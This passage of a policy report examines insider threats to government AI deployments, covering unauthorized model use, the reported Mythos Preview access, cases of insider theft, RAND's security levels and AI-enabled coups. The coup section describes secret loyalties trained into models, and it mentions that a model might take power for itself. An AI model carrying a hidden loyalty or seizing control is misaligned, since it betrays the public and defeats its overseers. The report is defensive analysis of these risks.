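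If an administrator runs a second instance, the official service's log remains complete and accurate but contains nothing about the misuse, so an auditor who read only that log would find nothing wrong. The best evidence would be in records of the machines. A one-terabyte model would occupy ten or more of the chips in the earlier example, so colleagues might notice that the chips were unavailable, or a report might show more chips in use than approved jobs could explain. A smaller model would be easier to hide. These records are useful only if the administrator cannot edit them.

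Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to stop an administrator from running the model without permission, because only the answers have to leave the system. At one megabit per second, a 500-page answer takes eight seconds to send. If the agency has connected the model to its databases, a borrowed key might also let the administrator search them through the model, which a thief with only a copy could not do. But the agency can stop the misuse the day it finds out, by cancelling the key or shutting down the instance.

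RAND's study offers little guidance on this problem because it covered only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and left the misuse of legitimate interfaces to other research. Some of its advice would still help. For example, an administrator who cannot read the weights files cannot load them into a second instance. But an agency could protect the files well and still leave a working access key where a dozen contractors can read it.

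### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of someone running a model without permission, as opposed to copying it, involves a private company. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and held it back from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. Only selected organizations could use it, for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing.

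Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had seen.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), which summarized Bloomberg's reporting, the group used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI. It is unclear from published accounts whether this person was an administrator or an ordinary user with too much access.

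The reports describe people using the model, which they could do without copying its weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. The group reportedly still had access when the story broke, so the access lasted at least two weeks. California's state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC (2026), later relayed Anthropic's statement that the unauthorized access had ended and that the company had no other similar concerns.

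It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the group before Bloomberg did. The company said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from reporters. If so, it missed the misuse for two weeks even though it was guarding this model with particular care. But Anthropic may have already seen something odd and still been looking into it.

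Fortune also repeated Bloomberg's report that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but Anthropic might be able to if the vendor's systems kept a full record of the group's requests.

The NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos at around the same time. There is no sign that the group reached any government system, and an agency's copy may have been on a separate network. But the group got in through a contractor's permissions and a vendor's servers, and government agencies also depend on contractors and vendors' servers.

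### The documents Linwei Ding took from Google

In the best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the chips, networking equipment and software that the company uses to train and run large models. The case did not involve model weights. Ding was an employee with permission to read the documents, not a contractor, but his case shows that an insider can copy AI secrets for a long time even at a company with good security.

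According to the original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads began on May 21, 2022 and continued until May 2023.

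Ding's uploads totaled more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said about 2,400 contained trade secrets, The Wire China reported in its account of the trial. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, that is only 14 gigabytes, which would take less than two minutes to send at one gigabit per second. A transfer limit that delayed the theft of a one-terabyte model by three months would have delayed Ding, who spread his uploads over a year, by about 31 hours.

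Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he was not planning to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his own company, and a colleague had been scanning his badge at the US office so that he appeared to be there.

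On December 29, Google received a tip about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Its staff then reviewed his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Google had recorded the evidence, but nobody had looked at it closely enough. The first person to question Ding had accepted his answer, as happened with the colleague who asked about Snowden's storage.

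A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August the judge left the trade secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

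On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

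Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, though he had told investors that he could copy and improve Google's technology. In messages shown at trial, the chairman of a Chinese company asked Ding about confidentiality, and Ding replied that it applied to Google's documents but not to what an engineer knows after leaving the job. That is a self-serving view of the law, but it illustrates why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider know-how harder to protect than weights.

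### What RAND recommended in 2024, and what has happened since

RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and set out five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker. The third level is designed to stop insiders and organized hackers. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a model could not be secure unless that number fell to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

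RAND's urgent recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and setting up an insider threat program. It also recommended "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. This could let a contractor maintain a server without being able to read the weights in its memory. The experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, but RAND said the technology was not yet ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

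The fifth level is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND said no company could reach it at the time and that developing the necessary measures might take around five years. Those measures would involve keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when the model was in use, supervising everyone with access, and preventing even approved people from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

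Governments already keep their classified networks separate from the public internet and require clearances for the people who use them. The NSA had both protections when Snowden took his files, but it couldn't reliably control what people with clearances removed. Putting a model on a classified network therefore protects it well from outside hackers, but much less from the agency's own administrators.

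It is hard to tell how far AI companies have followed RAND's advice, because they have reasons to keep their security arrangements private. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites a 2025 Anthropic publication on limiting outgoing data, so at least one leading developer has discussed the idea publicly. In their 2026 follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already have the basic measures for protecting know-how. They expected the strictest levels of protection to change how companies work and possibly to require government help.

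In December 2025, Congress ordered NSA guidance on protecting AI. The guidance could cover contractors who run a model for an agency as well as the company that trained it.

### Known leaks of model weights

The best-known leaks of model weights are from companies. RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had permanently leaked, and thought a second might qualify. It cited reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks became known because the weights appeared publicly online.

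The absence of a well-known theft of a government AI model is weak evidence that none has happened. A spy who stole one would have good reason not to publish it. The original would keep working, so its users would not notice the theft, and an agency that discovered it might classify it. Governments also haven't had these models for long, and a theft can take a long time to discover. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov only since March 2025, and Google took 19 months to find Ding's first upload.

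## Would replacing contractors with government staff reduce the danger?

Replacing contractors with government staff would probably reduce the danger, but by less than the contractor cases alone suggest. It would have kept Microsoft's engineers in China off the Defense Department's cloud systems. But Joshua Schulte, who stole the CIA's hacking tools, was a CIA employee, and Jack Teixeira, who posted military secrets online, served in the Air National Guard. Government staff also answer to senior officials, which is a weakness if an official wants to misuse an AI system.

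### The case for government administrators

An agency that employs its own administrators decides whom to hire and can check them before they start. Opexus learned of the Akhter brothers' hacking convictions only after hiring them.

Direct hiring also removes the companies between the government and the administrators. A government manager can reassign or discipline an employee, but has to go through the company to deal with a contractor. The Defense Department could not easily supervise Microsoft's digital escorts when the company's security plan did not mention that some of them worked for staffing firms.

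Federal agencies generally hire US citizens, so they would have no foreign workforce to supervise. They might also avoid cases like those of Minh Vong and John Kurrle, who let people abroad use their identities to get remote jobs. That would be harder in a job that requires going to a government office every day. But an agency can require contractors to come in too, so this advantage comes more from working on site than from being a government employee.

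### Joshua Schulte at the CIA

From 2012 to 2016, Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which spies on foreign computer networks. For part of that time he was also an administrator of a server the center used to build its tools. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the center moved him to another branch in March 2016 after he fell out with a colleague. In April he used his administrator's powers to regain control of a project he had lost in the move.

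The center's leaders found out, warned him and ordered that administrator privileges be moved from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before he lost his permissions, and it stayed open. On April 20, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the center's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

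Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), the agency did not know about the theft until then. The CIA did not monitor individual users' activity on the network, users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable media. All of this met the CIA's requirements at the time. The task force could determine only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It added that if a foreign state had received the files and not published them, the CIA "might still be unaware of the loss".

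The task force thought WikiLeaks had probably not obtained the folder that held the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. This somewhat supports RAND's view that the size of a model's weights helps defenders.

Schulte stole from the CIA despite the advantages of government staffing. The agency employed him directly, owned the network, and caught his first abuse of privileges within weeks. But its managers failed to end his open session or to keep logs where he could not delete them, and a company could have made the same mistakes. His 40-year sentence also covers other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images, so it is a poor measure of how seriously the court took the theft.

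### Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard

Teixeira's main job was to maintain and troubleshoot classified workstations at a base in Massachusetts. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), this work required access to a Top Secret network, which also let him read the intelligence on it. Technicians did not need to read it, but some people in the unit believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to look at anything they could find. The unit even encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered.

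Teixeira ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his work. From early 2022 he posted what he found on Discord, a chat platform, to impress online friends, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He reportedly typed out passages at first, then took documents home and photographed them.

His colleagues noticed suspicious behavior at least four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. Once, they saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he did. Superiors twice ordered him to stop. Three people who knew they had to report such incidents to security officials deliberately did not. The Air Force Inspector General found that some unit members feared the officials would "overreact", and that a full report from any of the three might have shortened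 the leak by several months.

Teixeira's supervisors had the authority to stop him under a clear chain of command, but they mostly kept the problem within the unit. Direct vetting did not help much either. His background check had turned up some negative information, but the government still gave him a clearance and, as was normal, did not pass the details on to his unit. On night shifts, members of his three-person crew could work alone for hours and print classified documents with no controls.

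The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action*. A civilian court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison. He later pleaded guilty at a court-martial to obstructing justice, under an agreement that called for a dishonorable discharge and no further jail time (Casey, 2025, *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice*).

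### How employees and contractors compare

Other government employees in technical jobs have tried to pass secrets to foreign governments. Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* describes how he offered secrets to a friendly country in 2025, writing that he did not share the Trump administration's values. After the FBI received a tip, one of its agents posed as a foreign official.

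Laatsch copied the secrets by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his clothing, which an alarm for large downloads cannot detect. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026 (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

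Jareh Dalke was an NSA employee who worked as a security designer for less than a month in 2022, then tried to give classified information to Russia. He received almost 22 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*. The closest contractor case is that of Abraham Lemma, who pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026 to conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia. The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) lists three agencies where he had been an IT contractor.

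Many of the same weaknesses appear in both groups.

| Weakness | Among contractors | Among government staff |
|---|---|---|
| Access continued after it should have ended | Muneeb Akhter's connection stayed open after Opexus fired him | Schulte's hidden session stayed open after he lost his privileges |
| Warnings did not reach the right people | The NSA never saw the CIA's adverse entry about Edward Snowden | Teixeira's unit did not see his background check, and security officials did not get full reports from the unit |
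| Several people used one password | Sohaib Akhter said this about Opexus's databases | The CIA found this on Schulte's network |
| Theft went unnoticed | Harold Martin took files for about 20 years | The CIA learned of its loss from WikiLeaks |
| People abroad did the work | Microsoft's engineers in China; Vong's helper in Shenyang | None of these cases |

Government staffing would help with the last weakness. The others come from how an organization manages access, and an agency that manages it badly would have the same problems with its own staff.

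Counting cases cannot show whether contractors or government staff are riskier. Contractors make up roughly a quarter of the people in the government's continuous vetting system. If all of these people were equally likely to misuse their access, there would be about three cases involving employees or service members for every one involving a contractor. The well-known cases are split more evenly, but there are too few to support a conclusion, and they are well known partly because the offenders leaked to the public or got caught.

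### Cost and expertise

Microsoft's Indy Crowley told ProPublica that Defense Department officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud, but he thought this would be too expensive. He was talking about Microsoft's payroll, but an agency would have to compete for the same engineers and pay them within federal salary limits. The cost objection is weaker than it sounds, because Google says it already staffs its sensitive government systems with US citizens.

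The lack of expertise that Matthew Erickson pointed out is a bigger problem. A skilled government administrator could judge an engineer's commands better than most escorts could, but would still need the engineer to find the fault and the company to write the patch.

Government staff could install an AI model's weights, run its servers and control its system prompt, but the agency would still depend on the developer for each new version. An agency could reasonably start by giving its own employees the few accounts that can read the weights, change the prompt or edit the logs, and leaving contractors the tasks that don't require that access.

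### How insiders could use AI to seize power

Government staffing protects an AI system only if the officials in charge want to protect it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, warns that a few people who control advanced AI could use it to seize power.

In the past, someone staging a coup needed many helpers. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep ministries running, and any of them could refuse or warn others. Forethought argues that AI able to do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into a model that appears to serve everyone, then wait until the government or the army depends on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for hacking,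 weapons design and planning.

The insiders might be executives or engineers at an AI company, who could plant a secret loyalty during training. They might instead be a head of state or military commanders, who could order that a system obey them personally. The two groups might also work together, with the officials providing legal authority and the company providing technical access. In any of these cases, someone may have to install the altered model or remove its safeguards. If that person is an administrator at an outside company, the company might refuse, whereas officials can dismiss a government employee who refuses and give the task to someone else.

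The argument depends on AI replacing most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and no government has yet handed that much of its work to AI. Soldiers can still refuse to take part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would also have to trust the AI. They could not easily use people to control it during the coup, so a model with goals of its own might take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would also endanger everyone else.

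Forethought's remedies include testing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable ones. An agency can let other institutions use a model without letting them copy it, so wider access need not conflict with RAND's advice to let fewer people reach a model's weights.

### Can companies act as a check on government?

An outside company may be better able than a government employee to refuse an unlawful order. It has its own lawyers and other customers, and it can sue the government, as Anthropic did when the Defense Department punished it for refusing to drop two limits on Claude.

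Companies are an unreliable check, however. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court's approval. AT&T, a much larger company, helped the agency. In 2008 Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to companies that had assisted the NSA, which reduced the legal risk of helping. A company that depends on government contracts also has a strong reason to cooperate.

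Critics reply that unelected companies should not hold a veto over what a government does. The Defense Department made a similar complaint about Anthropic. The objection is strong against a company that could secretly disable a model during an operation, because nobody could overrule it in time. It is weaker against a company that openly declines a contract, because the government can still hire a competitor or ask Congress to change the law, and the public can see that there is a dispute.

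Exposing an unlawful order is harder than refusing one, especially if the order is classified. A contractor's employee may also have less legal protection than a government employee, as Snowden has argued about his own case.

### The access given to DOGE staff

Officials can also grant excessive access themselves. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff sought access to computer systems across the government to look for waste and fraud. Supporters argued that an elected president's appointees were entitled to see the government's data. Nineteen states sued over DOGE's access to the Treasury systems that pay most federal bills.

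According to a sworn declaration by Joseph Gioeli, a career Treasury official, the department hired a young software engineer, Marko Elez, as an employee and meant to let him read its payment systems but not change them. On February 5, staff mistakenly gave him permission to change one database. They discovered the error the next day, and their initial review found no sign that he had used the permission. Judge Jeannette Vargas blocked the DOGE team's access later that month and criticized the Treasury for rushing the process. She relaxed the order after the department described its vetting and training.

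The Social Security Administration holds records on nearly everyone in the country. A federal judge restricted the DOGE team's access to them in March 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court and disclosed that team members had shared agency data through an outside company's server, which the agency had not approved for this purpose. The agency could not determine exactly what they had shared.

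These records show that government employment and a chain of command can fail to limit access when leaders are in a hurry to expand it, though not that anyone altered a payment or planned to seize power.

### Safeguards that depend on honest officials

Several safeguards that work against a rogue contractor fail if senior officials are complicit. A background check can identify a risky applicant, but an official can ignore the result. Requiring a second person to approve an administrator's actions stops a contractor who acts alone, because the second person has no reason to help. But a senior official may be able to order both people to cooperate, or choose two who are already willing.

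Audit logs help a manager catch misuse, unless the manager ordered it, in which case the logs may never reach anyone who would object. Comparing a model's files with the approved version exposes a contractor's secret change, but an official who controls approvals can approve the altered version. Cutting off his account quickly would have stopped Muneeb Akhter, but a dishonest official could use the same power to remove an administrator who refuses an order.

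A safeguard can constrain senior officials only if it involves people they cannot easily command or dismiss. An inspector general could receive the logs automatically. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. If a congressional committee also received the logs, officials would have to silence both to hide what they had done.
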